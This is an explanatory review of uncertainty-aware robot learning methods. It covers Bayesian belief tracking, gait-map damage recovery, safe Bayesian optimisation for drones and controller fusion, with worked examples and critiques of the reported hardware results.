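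Nguyen, Katt and colleagues (2023) applied Bayesian reinforcement learning to a physical robot in *On-Robot Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which the robot can't observe the full state.) They divide the world into a robot part and a human part. A good simulator can predict how the robot's arm moves, so they treat the robot part as known. They represent the human's behaviour with neural networks and need to train only these networks. They can then use Bayes' rule to update the two parts separately after each step.

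The belief consists of many particles, each of which is a guess at both the current state and the networks' weights. To update the belief, the robot repeatedly picks a particle, simulates the action it has just taken, and compares the simulated observation with the real one. It keeps the particle if the two observations match and discards it otherwise.

Suppose a worker has one of two habits. With habit A, she reaches for the screwdriver first 80 per cent of the time, and with habit B, 30 per cent of the time. The robot starts with 1,000 particles, half for each habit, and each particle predicts what she will reach for first. When she reaches for the screwdriver, the predictions of about 400 A particles and 150 B particles match. A's share rises from half of all the particles to 400/550, or 73 per cent, of the matching particles, which agrees with Bayes' rule.

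If no particle ever predicts what the robot sees, this procedure cannot fill the new belief. This would happen if a person did something outside every candidate model, so a practical system needs a fallback. This failure is the particle version of the earlier problem with hypotheses that have zero prior probability.

The robot chooses an action by building a tree of possible futures. Each simulation starts from a randomly chosen particle and follows a sequence of actions and observations. After many simulations, the robot takes the action with the highest average return. Later branches depend on what the robot would have observed by then, so the plan can include an action taken only to gain information.

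In the example, suppose each habit calls for a different tool. Bringing the right tool is worth 10 and the wrong one −10. If the robot acts at once, it has an even chance of being right, so its expected return is 0. It could instead watch one reach first, which lowers its return by 1. A reach for the screwdriver then makes habit A 73 per cent likely, and any other reach makes habit B 78 per cent likely. Acting on the more probable habit gives an average of 5, or 4 after subtracting 1 for the wait, which is much better than acting at once.

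The belief-based robot waits because the observation will improve its next decision, and it stops waiting when further observations aren't worth the delay. A policy trained on CVaR or with a disagreement penalty might also wait, but only because waiting is safe. The belief-based robot still maximises average return, so it would accept a small risk of a serious accident if the expected gain were large enough.

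Nguyen and colleagues tested the method in two human-robot interaction tasks in which the robot was uncertain about the person's behaviour. They report nearly optimal performance after a handful of real episodes. The robot learns this quickly partly because it retains what it learns about the person from one episode to the next and uses none of those episodes to learn how its own arm moves.

They argue that domain randomisation cannot use expert knowledge in this way, but that seems too strong, since choosing sensible ranges for friction and mass also takes expert knowledge. The clearer difference is that a belief changes when the evidence contradicts the expert.

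### Doing the planning in advance

Building a tree at every step may take too long for a car approaching pedestrians. *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization* (Lee, Hou and colleagues, 2020) moves most of this work into training. Its policy network receives the current belief as an input and learns in simulation how to act on it.

The method starts from a set of experts, each of which solves the task as though it knew the hidden facts. In one of its simulated tasks, a vehicle has to get past pedestrians who are walking towards unknown goals. If the goals were known, an ordinary motion planner could find a safe path. The method combines the experts' advice according to the belief, and a learned policy adds a correction:

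action = combined expert action + learned correction

The correction matters most when the belief is divided. If one expert would pass a pedestrian on the left and another, equally probable, would pass on the right, a weighted average of their steering could send the vehicle straight ahead. Neither expert would slow down to see where the pedestrian goes, because each acts as if the pedestrian's path were already known, but the learned correction can add the braking.

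Lee and colleagues report that the correction improved on the combined experts in every task they tried, including one in which an arm reaches for a can on a shelf with noisy sensing. They also prove that, under idealised assumptions about PPO, training does not make the policy worse than its starting point. These results are for average return, so they don't establish that a physical vehicle would have fewer collisions, particularly around pedestrians who behave unlike the simulated ones.

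### Needing less data and failing less often

A robot that learns quickly has fewer failures while it learns, but this doesn't make the finished robot any more reliable. Suppose a data-efficient method needs 10 trials and fails in half of them, while a slower one needs 1,000 trials and fails in a tenth of them. The first method fails 5 times in training and the second fails 100 times. If both finished policies then fail in 5 per cent of runs, each will fail about 500 times in the next 10,000 runs.

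PILCO's cart-pole result and the limit of 11 attempts in *On Policy Learning Robust to Irreversible Events* both measure how much data learning takes. Needing few attempts is especially valuable in the second case, because some mistakes in handling an object cannot be undone. The human-robot results, obtained in a handful of episodes, also mainly measure how fast the robot learns and how well it performs at the end.

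Li and colleagues instead measured how good a policy they could get from a fixed dataset. This is closer to measuring reliability, because they held the data constant and the unpenalised walking policies fell in simulation. They don't give the number of hardware trials, so we cannot estimate a failure rate on hardware. BayRn measures real returns directly, but it optimises their average, which can hide rare failures.

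### Can the robot trust the disagreement?

All of this assumes that the uncertainty estimate matches the model's actual errors. A standard test is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall within a predicted range. If a model's errors are bell-shaped and its uncertainty is correct, about 68 per cent of outcomes should fall within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted mean. A model with lower coverage is overconfident.

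Singh, who did not help develop RWM-U, tested its released model on 200 seconds of simulated ANYmal D walking. At 100 steps, the length of an imagined run, the disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the prediction errors, but coverage was only 4.6 per cent. The model may have been trained on these recordings, which should, if anything, have improved its results.

Part of the high correlation arises because both errors and disagreement grow as the prediction goes on. When Singh compared predictions from the same run at the same depth, the correlation was 0.42. This is still clearly positive, so disagreement helps identify which predictions to distrust.

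The larger problem is that the disagreement understates the size of the error. It would have to be multiplied by 6.6 one step ahead, and by 31 at 100 steps, to reach 68 per cent coverage. A larger λ could make up for a constant factor, but this factor grows with the number of steps. A λ that is right for the first step therefore gives only about a fifth of the right penalty at the hundredth, so the policy is under-penalised most where the model is least accurate.

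Singh traces this to several causes. The five heads already disagree too little when predicting one step ahead. They also share one large network and differ in only about a tenth of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Five separately trained models were about twice as well calibrated, but still far too confident.

The released code also averages the five heads' predictions after every step and has every head continue from that average. This erases any lasting difference between the heads, much as PILCO does by drawing a fresh error at each step. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 per cent. The original calculation seems to miss errors that persist for a whole run.

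The variance that each head predicts for itself has a different fault. Li and colleagues describe it as a good estimate of chance variation. But the training loss draws a random sample from the head's prediction and squares its distance from the recorded value y. On average, this is

(μ − y)² + σ²

where μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation. The loss is smallest at σ = 0, however noisy the robot is. In the released model, the predicted standard deviation was about 1,800 times smaller than the typical error one step ahead. The policy never uses this number, so the fault does not affect the walking results. An engineer who reused it as a measure of risk would get a dangerously low figure.

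Recalibration only partly helps. Singh fitted one multiplier per prediction length on nine recorded episodes and tested it on the tenth. Coverage at one standard deviation came within ten percentage points of the expected 68 per cent at every length tested. At two standard deviations, coverage at 100 steps was 84 per cent instead of 95, because large errors, the kind that matter for rare failures, were more common than in a normal distribution.

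A more accurate model does not guarantee a better policy either. Singh built a separate physics simulation of ANYmal D and used it to test policies trained inside various learned models. Although the released model was overconfident, it produced policies that walked. Singh then trained 18 copies of it further on data from the new simulation. All 18 predicted that simulation better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed.

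Every model that Singh trained from scratch led to policies that fell or stood still. These models had far less data than the original, and the test covers one robot on flat simulated ground, so physical robots may behave differently. In a secondary analysis, Singh ran Li and colleagues' own walking policy inside each learned model. The policy's performance was a good guide to which models would produce policies that walk, so this check looks promising.

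## Recovering from damage by testing a few behaviours

A robot that loses a leg no longer moves the way its model predicts. It may only need to find one gait, or way of walking, that still works, rather than learn its dynamics again. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) prepared thousands of gaits for a six-legged robot and developed a method, Intelligent Trial and Error, for finding a good one in about a minute after damage. *Nature* published the paper in 2015. The robot only measures how fast it walks with each gait it tries and does not diagnose the fault.

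### Preparing the gaits

The robot has 18 motors, and 36 numbers define each gait. Searching over all 36 on a damaged robot would take far too many trials, so Cully and colleagues sorted gaits by the share of time that each of the six legs touches the ground. They rounded each share to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 types of gait.

An algorithm called MAP-Elites then looked for the fastest gait of each type in simulation. It started with 400 random gaits, then repeatedly picked a stored gait, changed some of its numbers at random and simulated the result, which could belong to a different type. It stored the new gait if it had none of that type yet, or only a slower one. After 40 million simulations, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits and their predicted speeds.

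The simulated robot was undamaged, so many of these predictions are wrong for a damaged one. But the map includes gaits that hardly use a particular leg, and some of them still work when that leg is gone.

### Learning about every gait from one trial

A Gaussian process models the difference between the map's predictions and the real speeds. Let m(x) be the predicted speed of gait x. After t trials, the posterior mean and variance of its real speed are

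μₜ(x) = m(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m)

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k

Here y − m lists the map's errors for the gaits tried so far. The vector k holds the correlation between x and each of those gaits, and the matrix K holds their correlations with each other, plus a small amount for measurement noise on the diagonal. The correlation between two gaits depends on the distance d between their leg-contact shares:

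k(d) = (1 + √5 d/ρ + 5d²/(3ρ²)) exp(−√5 d/ρ), with ρ = 0.4

The robot next tries the gait with the highest μₜ(x) + κσₜ(x). Cully and colleagues set κ to only 0.05 because most of the exploration had already happened in simulation. The search stops when the best measured speed is at least 90 per cent of the highest posterior mean in the map, or after 20 trials.

Suppose the robot has broken a leg, and three gaits differ only in how much of the time that leg is on the ground. It is on the ground 75 per cent of the time in gait A, 50 per cent in B and never in C. The correlations are 0.75 between A and B, 0.39 between B and C, and 0.17 between A and C. The table gives the mean speed in metres per second, with the standard deviation in brackets, ignoring measurement noise.

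| Gait | Before any trial | After A walks at 0.05 | After C walks at 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 (1) | 0.05 (0) | 0.05 (0) |
| B | 0.30 (1) | 0.10 (0.66) | 0.10 (0.60) |
| C | 0.24 (1) | 0.19 (0.99) | 0.21 (0) |

All three gaits start with the same standard deviation, so the robot tries A, which has the highest mean. A is 0.27 slower than predicted, which lowers B's mean by 0.75 × 0.27 = 0.20 and C's by only 0.17 × 0.27 = 0.05. The best measured speed, 0.05, is well below 90 per cent of C's new mean, 0.19, so the search continues. B now scores 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.66 = 0.13 and C scores 0.19 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.24, so the robot tries C. C reaches 0.21, slightly faster than expected, and no other gait has a higher mean, so the search stops.

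The robot never had to try B, because A's failure lowered B's expected performance too. The stopping rule uses only the means, so it ignores the large remaining uncertainty about B. This saves trials, but the robot may miss a faster gait.

The kernel width, ρ, controls how widely each trial's result affects the predictions for other gaits. In simulation, one trial noticeably changed the predictions for none of the other gaits at ρ = 0.2, about 10 per cent of the map at 0.4, and 80 per cent at 0.8. With a wide kernel, the search finishes sooner but can rule out good gaits that the robot has not tried.

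### Broken legs and stuck joints

Cully and colleagues tested the physical robot in six conditions. In each condition, they ran the search five times with each of eight separately generated maps, making 240 searches across all six. The baseline was a standard hand-designed gait that moves three legs at a time. The table gives median speeds in metres per second.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found | 5th to 95th percentile |
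|---|---|---|---|
| undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.26–0.36 |
| one leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.18–0.31 |
| one leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.18–0.26 |
| one leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17–0.26 |
| two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.12–0.24 |
| makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.21–0.33 |

In the four damaged conditions, excluding the repair, the search took a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds. The 95th percentile was 16 trials and 134 seconds. Only 2 of the 240 searches reached the limit of 20 trials.

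This is much stronger hardware evidence than most of the trials described so far provide, because it includes many repeated searches and reports the slow results as well as the typical ones. Even with two legs missing, about 95 per cent of the searches found a gait at least twice as fast as the standard one. But the robot walked for only five seconds in each trial, so the results do not show how long it could continue without falling.

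The standard gait is also an easy baseline, since nobody designed it for a robot with missing legs. Cully and colleagues made a harder comparison in simulation, because they expected that running it on the robot would take months and repeatedly break it. They removed each leg in turn and replaced parts of the method. These are the median speeds in metres per second:

| Search method | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
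|---|---|---|
| full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| random choice from the map | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Bayesian optimisation in the map, without its predicted speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| policy gradient in the map | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Bayesian optimisation over all 36 numbers | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| policy gradient over all 36 numbers | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Bayesian optimisation chooses trials using a probabilistic model of the results, while a policy gradient improves a gait through small changes. Most of the benefit comes from the map. Picking gaits from it at random already gives 0.21, and using the map as the prior for a Gaussian process adds another 0.05. Without the predicted speeds, Bayesian optimisation does no better than random choice, because 17 trials are too few to learn a six-dimensional function.

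The second physical robot was an arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. Cully and colleagues tested 14 kinds of damage, such as a joint stuck at 45 degrees, with 15 maps each. The gripper got within 5 cm of the bin's centre in 201 of 210 runs. It succeeded in every run for 12 kinds of damage, and in 60 and 80 per cent of runs for the other two. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation over the joint angles failed so often that, for most kinds of damage, its median run used all 31 allowed trials.

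In the two difficult cases, the map did not contain the arm positions that would have worked, so the robot could not find them by updating its predictions. Cully and colleagues blame their simple description of the arm's behaviour, which records only where the gripper ends up. A more detailed description might have kept the missing positions, though it would have made the map larger.

### Later versions

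Several later methods also use a collection of behaviours prepared in advance. *Reset-free trial and error* (2018) also builds its map with MAP-Elites, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019). The method assumes that some of the intact robot's best policies will still work after damage, which is plausible for a robot with many legs.

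*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) presents URSA, which learns its collection of skills on a physical robot instead of in a simulator. In simulated tests with a damaged upper-leg joint, URSA combined with Intelligent Trial and Error earned higher returns than DOMiNiC and DayDreamer. When a whole leg failed, DOMiNiC's requirement that every stored skill be nearly optimal was more useful than URSA's emphasis on variety. The paper also tests URSA on physical damage. Learning on the robot avoids simulator errors, but an intact robot still cannot measure how its skills will work after a leg breaks.

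Two papers from October 2026 examine how to judge a recovery. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) considers how a gait behaves when the robot repeats it, and measures the chosen gait again in a separate run, because the gait that did best in several short, noisy trials may have done so partly by luck. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) allows nine trials on soft-robot bodies that the method has not seen before, without any prepared collection. It scores each body by its worse result across two kinds of damage and keeps failed trials in the results, so success on an easier fault cannot hide a failure on a harder one.

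### Testing only settings that should be safe

Intelligent Trial and Error is not designed to avoid bad trials. Damage could make the six-legged robot flip over, and the software then recorded a speed of zero. A flying robot may not survive a similar mistake. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, therefore tuned a drone with a modified version of SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues had introduced earlier that year.

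SafeOpt also models performance with a Gaussian process, but it tests a setting a only if

μ(a) − βσ(a) ≥ the safety limit

Intelligent Trial and Error favours uncertain gaits because it adds a multiple of the standard deviation to each gait's predicted performance. SafeOpt subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation instead, and excludes gaits whose lower bound falls below a safety limit. In the earlier example, gait C was the one that worked, but with β = 2 its lower bound after the first trial would have been 0.19 − 2 × 0.99 = −1.79, so SafeOpt would not have tested it under a limit of zero.

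SafeOpt needs at least one setting that the engineers know to be safe. A test there makes the predictions for similar settings more certain, which may bring their lower bounds above the limit. Within the safe set, SafeOpt tests the most uncertain setting among those that could still be the best and those where a good result would add new settings to the set. The safe set can grow step by step, but the algorithm will not cross a band of unsafe settings to reach a better region beyond it.

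### Flights with a quadrotor

The drone was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, and an overhead camera system measured its motion. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two numbers that determine how strongly the drone corrects its position and speed. In each test, they had the drone move one metre sideways and scored the first five seconds. They set the safety limit slightly below the performance of a poor but stable starting controller.

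None of the 30 settings that SafeOpt tested fell below the limit, and the final controller moved the drone quickly and smoothly. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with a setting that makes the drone unstable, because the model was most uncertain there. Berkenkamp and colleagues inferred this from the algorithm and do not report testing that setting in flight. If each test had the same independent chance of falling below the limit, 30 safe tests would only show with 95 per cent confidence that this chance is at most 9.5 per cent.

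The safety limit has to apply to the right quantity. In Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, the same group tuned a more complex controller and at first limited only its position error. Aggressive settings reduce this error but amplify measurement noise, which can make the drone crash. The algorithm classified such settings as safe, and the researchers stopped the run after a serious crash. They then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the drone could rotate, with a separate lower bound for each limit. With both limits, the search stopped expanding before breaking either one.

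They also tuned the controller to fly in a circle of one metre radius. Treating speed as another input to the Gaussian process let them use results from slow flights to find safe settings for faster ones. The drone went from 1 to 1.8 metres per second while staying within its limits, and the best settings became less aggressive as speed increased.

### When the assumed smoothness is wrong

In these flights, the kernel's length-scale represented how quickly the researchers expected performance to change between settings. Suppose the prior mean is at the limit and a safe setting scores one prior standard deviation above it. SafeOpt then checks whether a setting 0.1 away is safe to test. With the length-scale of 0.05 from the first flights, the two settings have a correlation of 0.14 and the new setting's lower bound is 1.84 standard deviations below the limit, so the drone does not test it.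 With a length-scale of 0.5, the correlation is 0.95 and the lower bound is 0.34 standard deviations above the limit, so the drone tests it. If performance actually drops sharply over that distance, the drone may crash on a setting that the algorithm classified as safe.

Berkenkamp and colleagues kept the length-scales fixed during each run. Early tests cover only a small region, so fitting the length-scales to the drone's own data could produce a model whose confidence bounds exclude the true function.

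A suitable length-scale alone does not give a guarantee. The proof also requires a known upper limit B on the function's norm, which measures how large and how irregular the function is for the chosen kernel. If f(x) = Σ αⱼk(x, xⱼ), then

‖f‖² = Σ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where the second sum runs over all pairs i and j. A single bump of height 0.5 has a norm of 0.5. Now add a bump of height 5 and one of height −5 at two points with a correlation of 0.9. The function is only 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 at the first point and −0.5 at the second, but its norm is √(25 + 25 − 45) = 2.24, because it changes so quickly between them.

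The proof then sets

β = B + 4ν√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where ν limits the measurement noise and γ is the most information that the tests so far could have provided about the function. If B is correct, the noise satisfies its limit and the starting setting is safe, then every tested setting is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. This covers the whole run, not each test separately.

In the first flights, Berkenkamp and colleagues used β = 2 instead, because the formula can be too conservative for experiments. They acknowledge that a constant β roughly limits the chance of failure at each test, not over the whole run. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) write in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they know of used such a shortcut and so lost its theoretical guarantee. They found tighter formulas for β that are practical to use, but these still need B, which is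 very hard to derive from what engineers know about a robot. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that a wrong B led to significant safety violations in numerical experiments. It concludes that algorithms of this type cannot currently be guaranteed safe in practice while they depend on B.

Fiedler and colleagues propose using an upper limit L on the function's slope instead. If performance at a setting is 1 above the safety threshold and the slope is at most 5, every setting within 0.2 of it must be safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues had removed a slope limit from SafeOpt because they found it harder to choose than a kernel. Engineers can at least interpret L directly, as the largest loss of performance from a small change in a setting, which seems a good reason to prefer it to B. But if L is too low, the algorithm can still test an unsafe setting.

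Another approach estimates the norm from the data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this and includes a hardware experiment. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) adds statistical guarantees and reports real-world experiments. In a simple example from the 2025 paper, SafeOpt was either too cautious or tested unsafe settings, depending on the norm it assumed, while the paper's own method explored safely. Estimating the norm still requires an assumption about untested settings, because a function can be smooth wherever the robot has tested it and drop sharply just beyond.

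### Recovery and avoidance

Intelligent Trial and Error shortens the time that a damaged robot is out of action. It is judged by the share of faults it recovers from, how long recovery takes and how well the robot works afterwards, and a few falls along the way may be acceptable. SafeOpt is meant to prevent failures while engineers improve a working robot, so one crash can outweigh the benefit of a better controller. Neither set of trials measured how often the chosen gait or controller would fail over months of use.

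A damaged robot would ideally recover without risking more damage. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery* cites earlier work that uses simulated behaviour as the prior for a safe search. SafeOpt needs a safe setting to start from, but the damage may have made the old gait unsafe, and predictions made for an intact robot may be far too optimistic. The robot might have to begin by standing still or moving very slowly, and if even those are unsafe, SafeOpt's safety guarantee does not apply.

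## Relying on a trusted controller when the learned policy is unsure

SafeOpt needs one setting that engineers already know to be safe. For many tasks, they have a whole controller they know to be safe, such as a set of rules that steers a mobile robot towards its goal and away from obstacles. Hand-designed controllers are often slow or clumsy, but engineers can inspect and test them. A learned policy is usually better in familiar conditions but may behave erratically elsewhere. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2021) combines the two so that the robot relies more on the hand-designed controller where the policy is more uncertain.

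### Combining two actions

In Bayesian Controller Fusion (BCF), the policy and the controller each give a Gaussian distribution for every action, such as the forward speed. BCF multiplies the two densities and rescales the result so that its total probability is one. This follows from Bayes' rule if every action is equally likely beforehand and the two outputs are independent pieces of evidence. The product is another Gaussian, with mean and variance

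μ = (σ_c² μ_p + σ_p² μ_c) / (σ_p² + σ_c²)

σ² = σ_p² σ_c² / (σ_p² + σ_c²)

where p stands for the policy and c for the controller. The formula weights each mean by its precision, which is one divided by its variance.

Suppose the policy's action is 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the controller's is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The controller has four times the precision, so it gets 80 per cent of the weight. The combined distribution has a mean of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.36 and a standard deviation of about 0.22. The robot then draws its action from this distribution.

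The robot can instead switch completely to the controller when the policy's uncertainty passes a threshold. *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots* (Rana, Haviland and colleagues, 2021) argues that abrupt switching can make a robot jitter, while fusion moves smoothly between the two behaviours. But fusion never removes the policy's influence completely. If the policy's standard deviation is 1 and the controller's is 0.5, the policy keeps 20 per cent of the weight, however bad its action is.

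### When the two actions conflict

The combined standard deviation of 0.22 is smaller than either of the originals and does not depend on the means, so it would still be 0.22 if the policy's action were −1.0 instead of 1.0. This makes sense for two independent measurements of one length, where the second measurement adds information. But a robot may have several good actions, and averaging two of them can produce a bad one.

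Rana and colleagues acknowledge that averaging two confident but opposed actions could be unsafe. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, and the policy steers left at −0.8 while the controller steers right at 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The combined action has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.18, so the robot drives at the obstacle with a narrower distribution than either system gave. Lee and colleagues' averaged experts had the same problem with pedestrians. Rana and colleagues suggest replacing the single Gaussian with a mixture that keeps both peaks. The robot would also have to commit to one peak, because drawing a fresh action 100 times a second would make it alternate between left and right and still go roughly straight.

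The multiplication does contain a measure of the conflict, which BCF discards when it rescales. Before rescaling, the area under the product is proportional to exp(−d²/2), where

d² = (μ_p − μ_c)² / (σ_p² + σ_c²)

In the first example d is 1.4, and in the steering example it is 4.5. An engineer could compute d at every step and give the controller full control, or stop the robot, when d is too large. A small combined standard deviation should not be the only safety check.

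### Where the two standard deviations come from

The policy's distribution comes from an ensemble of ten, each trained with soft actor-critic. Its variance is

σ_p² = average of the members' own variances + variance of their means

Only the spread of the ensemble members' means measures disagreement. The spread within each member is the random variation that soft actor-critic encourages for exploration. If the means have a standard deviation of 0.4 and each member has its own standard deviation of 0.3, the total standard deviation is √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5. Rana and colleagues treat this total as an approximate measure of epistemic uncertainty, although it would still be 0.3 if all ten members agreed exactly.

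The controller's standard deviation comes from adding simulated sensor noise to its input many times and measuring how much its action varies. It has a minimum set by hand, because otherwise the controller's distribution could become so narrow that the policy would have no effect. In practice this minimum usually determined the standard deviation, so it is nearly the same everywhere, including places where the controller works poorly. Changes in the weighting therefore come almost entirely from the ensemble.

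The minimum also affects training, because BCF chooses the robot's actions then too. At first the ensemble varies widely, so the controller guides exploration, and the policy gains influence as it learns. On the navigation task, minimums between 0.5 and 1 worked best. With much smaller values the policy had too little influence to learn, and with larger ones the controller gave too little guidance.

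The independence assumption is also doubtful. A policy that learned from actions partly chosen by the controller may share some of the controller's tendencies, and both systems may use the same sensors. If a laser scanner does not detect a glass door, both may choose a high speed towards it, and BCF would narrow the distribution around that speed.

### Office corridors and a robot arm

Rana and colleagues trained policies in simulation and used them on two physical robots without further training. The first was a wheeled GuiaBot with a laser scanner, whose hand-designed controller tended to oscillate between obstacles and get stuck. The second was a Franka Emika Panda arm with seven joints, whose controller moved the hand straight to a goal but ignored manipulability, a measure of how easily the arm can move in any direction from its current pose.

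In simulation, navigation was scored by success, with a deduction for routes longer than the shortest one. BCF and the policy alone both scored 0.96 in the training arenas, while the controller scored 0.30. In an unfamiliar arena, BCF scored 0.91, the policy alone 0.78 and the controller 0.27. For the arm, all three methods reached every goal in the region used for training. In ten trials outside that region, the policy alone succeeded in 80 per cent, while BCF and the controller succeeded in all ten.

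These are the results on the physical robots:

| Method | Office route 1 | Office route 2 | Arm: goals reached | Arm: average manipulability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| controller alone | 274 s | 277 s | 98.2% | 0.063 |
| policy alone | collision | collision | 78.6% | 0.080 |
| BCF | 135 s | 117 s | 98.2% | 0.084 |

The office test used only two routes and reports a single time per method on each, with no spread, which suggests one run each. This is too few to estimate a collision rate. BCF's time on the first route is also puzzling, because it implies an average speed of 0.31 metres per second over 41.2 metres, above the stated limit of 0.25. The most informative detail is that ensemble uncertainty was high in the area where the policy alone had crashed, and BCF relied mainly on the controller there and got through.

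The evidence from the arm is much better. The paper does not state the number of goals, but the percentages fit 56 goals per method, with 55 successes for BCF, 44 for the policy and 55 for the controller. If so, a gap this large between BCF and the policy would arise by chance only about once in 1,000 comparisons. However, the policy was trained on goals in only part of the workspace, while the test goals came from all of it. A policy trained on the whole workspace might have failed less often.

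BCF reached no more goals than the controller, but its manipulability was about a third higher. Fusion therefore let the arm use the policy's better movements without losing the controller's reliability. With one failure in 56, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is still about 8 per cent.

### Slowing down when a collision is uncertain

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) used low speed as the fallback in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, so they needed no second controller. Their robots learned to avoid obstacles partly by hitting them, and the low speed was meant to keep early collisions gentle.

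A network takes a camera image and a planned series of commands and gives a score f. The logistic function L(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) turns this score into a probability of collision. To estimate uncertainty, Kahn and colleagues train several networks on different random samples of the data. They also use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of each network, and repeat the prediction several times. The robot then chooses the commands with the lowest cost:

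P = L(mean of f + λ × standard deviation of f)

cost = task cost + P × w × speed²

The weight λ sets how much uncertainty raises the collision estimate, and w sets the penalty for a collision. Suppose the mean of f is −3, which by itself gives a collision probability P of 4.7 per cent. With λ = 2, a standard deviation of 0.2 raises P to 6.9 per cent and a standard deviation of 1 raises it to 27 per cent. Suppose also that the task cost is the shortfall from a target of 1.6 metres per second, w is 5 and P does not depend on speed. The best speed is then about 1.4 metres per second with the smaller standard deviation and 0.4 with the larger.

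Kahn and colleagues measure the spread of the scores before applying the logistic function because that function shrinks differences between scores when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Scores of −12, −8 and −4 differ widely, but all three correspond to collision probabilities below 2 per cent.

Any extra penalty might make a robot's collisions gentler simply by slowing it down. To check this, a simulated drone was also trained with a constant in place of the uncertainty term. Small constants did not make training safer, and a very large one did so only by making the drone much slower. The uncertainty estimate gave a better trade-off between safety and speed, which is good evidence that it responded to the surroundings.

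They then trained a Parrot Bebop 2 drone to fly past one obstacle, five times with the uncertainty term and five times without. A pilot took over when a crash was imminent, and each takeover counted as a collision. With the term, the drone had substantially fewer collisions, especially at high speed, but after training it flew slower than the target speed. On a small physical car, with two training runs per setting, the term reduced crashes above 0.6 metres per second by 13 per cent. After training, both versions of the car avoided collisions in almost 70 per cent of runs. The term therefore seems to have made learning less damaging without making the finished car more reliable.

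### Steering away from uncertainty

Slowing down is not always safe, for example on a motorway. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, therefore removed speed from the uncertainty penalty. Their simulated vehicle compares 11 headings and chooses the one with the lowest

cost = 200 × variance of P + 25 × mean of P + 2 × time to goal

Here P is the predicted collision probability, and its mean and variance come from 100 predictions, 20 from each of five networks with dropout.

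Suppose passing close to a pedestrian takes 5 seconds and a wide turn takes 6, and both have a mean P of 0.1. If the variance is 0.04 for the close pass and 0.005 for the turn, their costs are 20.5 and 15.5, so the vehicle takes the wide turn. Without the variance term, the costs would be 12.5 and 14.5, and the vehicle would pass close to the pedestrian.

In simulation, uncertainty rose when the researchers added sensor noise, dropped some observations, or hid the pedestrian's position or speed. The vehicle had fewer collisions with the variance term than without it in three of these four conditions, and about as many with dropped observations. The researchers did not test the method on a physical vehicle.

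The method was less successful at detecting unfamiliar behaviour. The vehicle had trained with pedestrians who moved aside for it, and its uncertainty did not rise significantly when it met some who did not. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that these pedestrians' motion may have resembled the training data, since cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines when they are far away. They also suspect that dropout gave overconfident estimates. Using the variance of P may have contributed too, because the logistic function compresses differences before the variance is measured.

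### Switching controllers and asking for help

More recent systems use disagreement to trigger a complete change of control. *SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) trains ensembles to imitate demonstrations of laboratory tasks. It sets a threshold at the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile of the variance between members' actions during successful runs. If the variance exceeds this threshold for most of the last eight to ten steps in more than two parts of the action, a rule-based controller takes over.

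In simulation, with ten networks and the best threshold for each task, the switch raised success from 93 to 99 per cent for lifting an object, from 69 to 97 per cent for moving one, and from 55 to 67 per cent for inserting a vial into a rack. Each figure comes from 300 attempts. The paper gives no success rate for the rule-based controller alone, so it is unclear whether the hybrid is better than using that controller throughout.

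Even with the switch, between 23 and 35 per cent of insertion attempts ended with a dropped or badly tilted vial, depending on the ensemble and threshold. A slightly misplaced vial sometimes caused no rise in disagreement, and the backup could not recover a toppled vial. In the lifting task, the backup sometimes took control at a bad moment and tipped the object over. Jones and colleagues also ran the system on a physical Franka arm, but they do not report how many trials they ran.

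*RESETTLE* (2026) reports that disagreement triggered a recovery in 24 per cent of failed runs and 8 per cent of successful ones for the robot policy SmolVLA. For another policy, FastWAM, the rates in one setting were 53 and 11 per cent. The trigger therefore fired more often in failed runs, but it still missed many of them.

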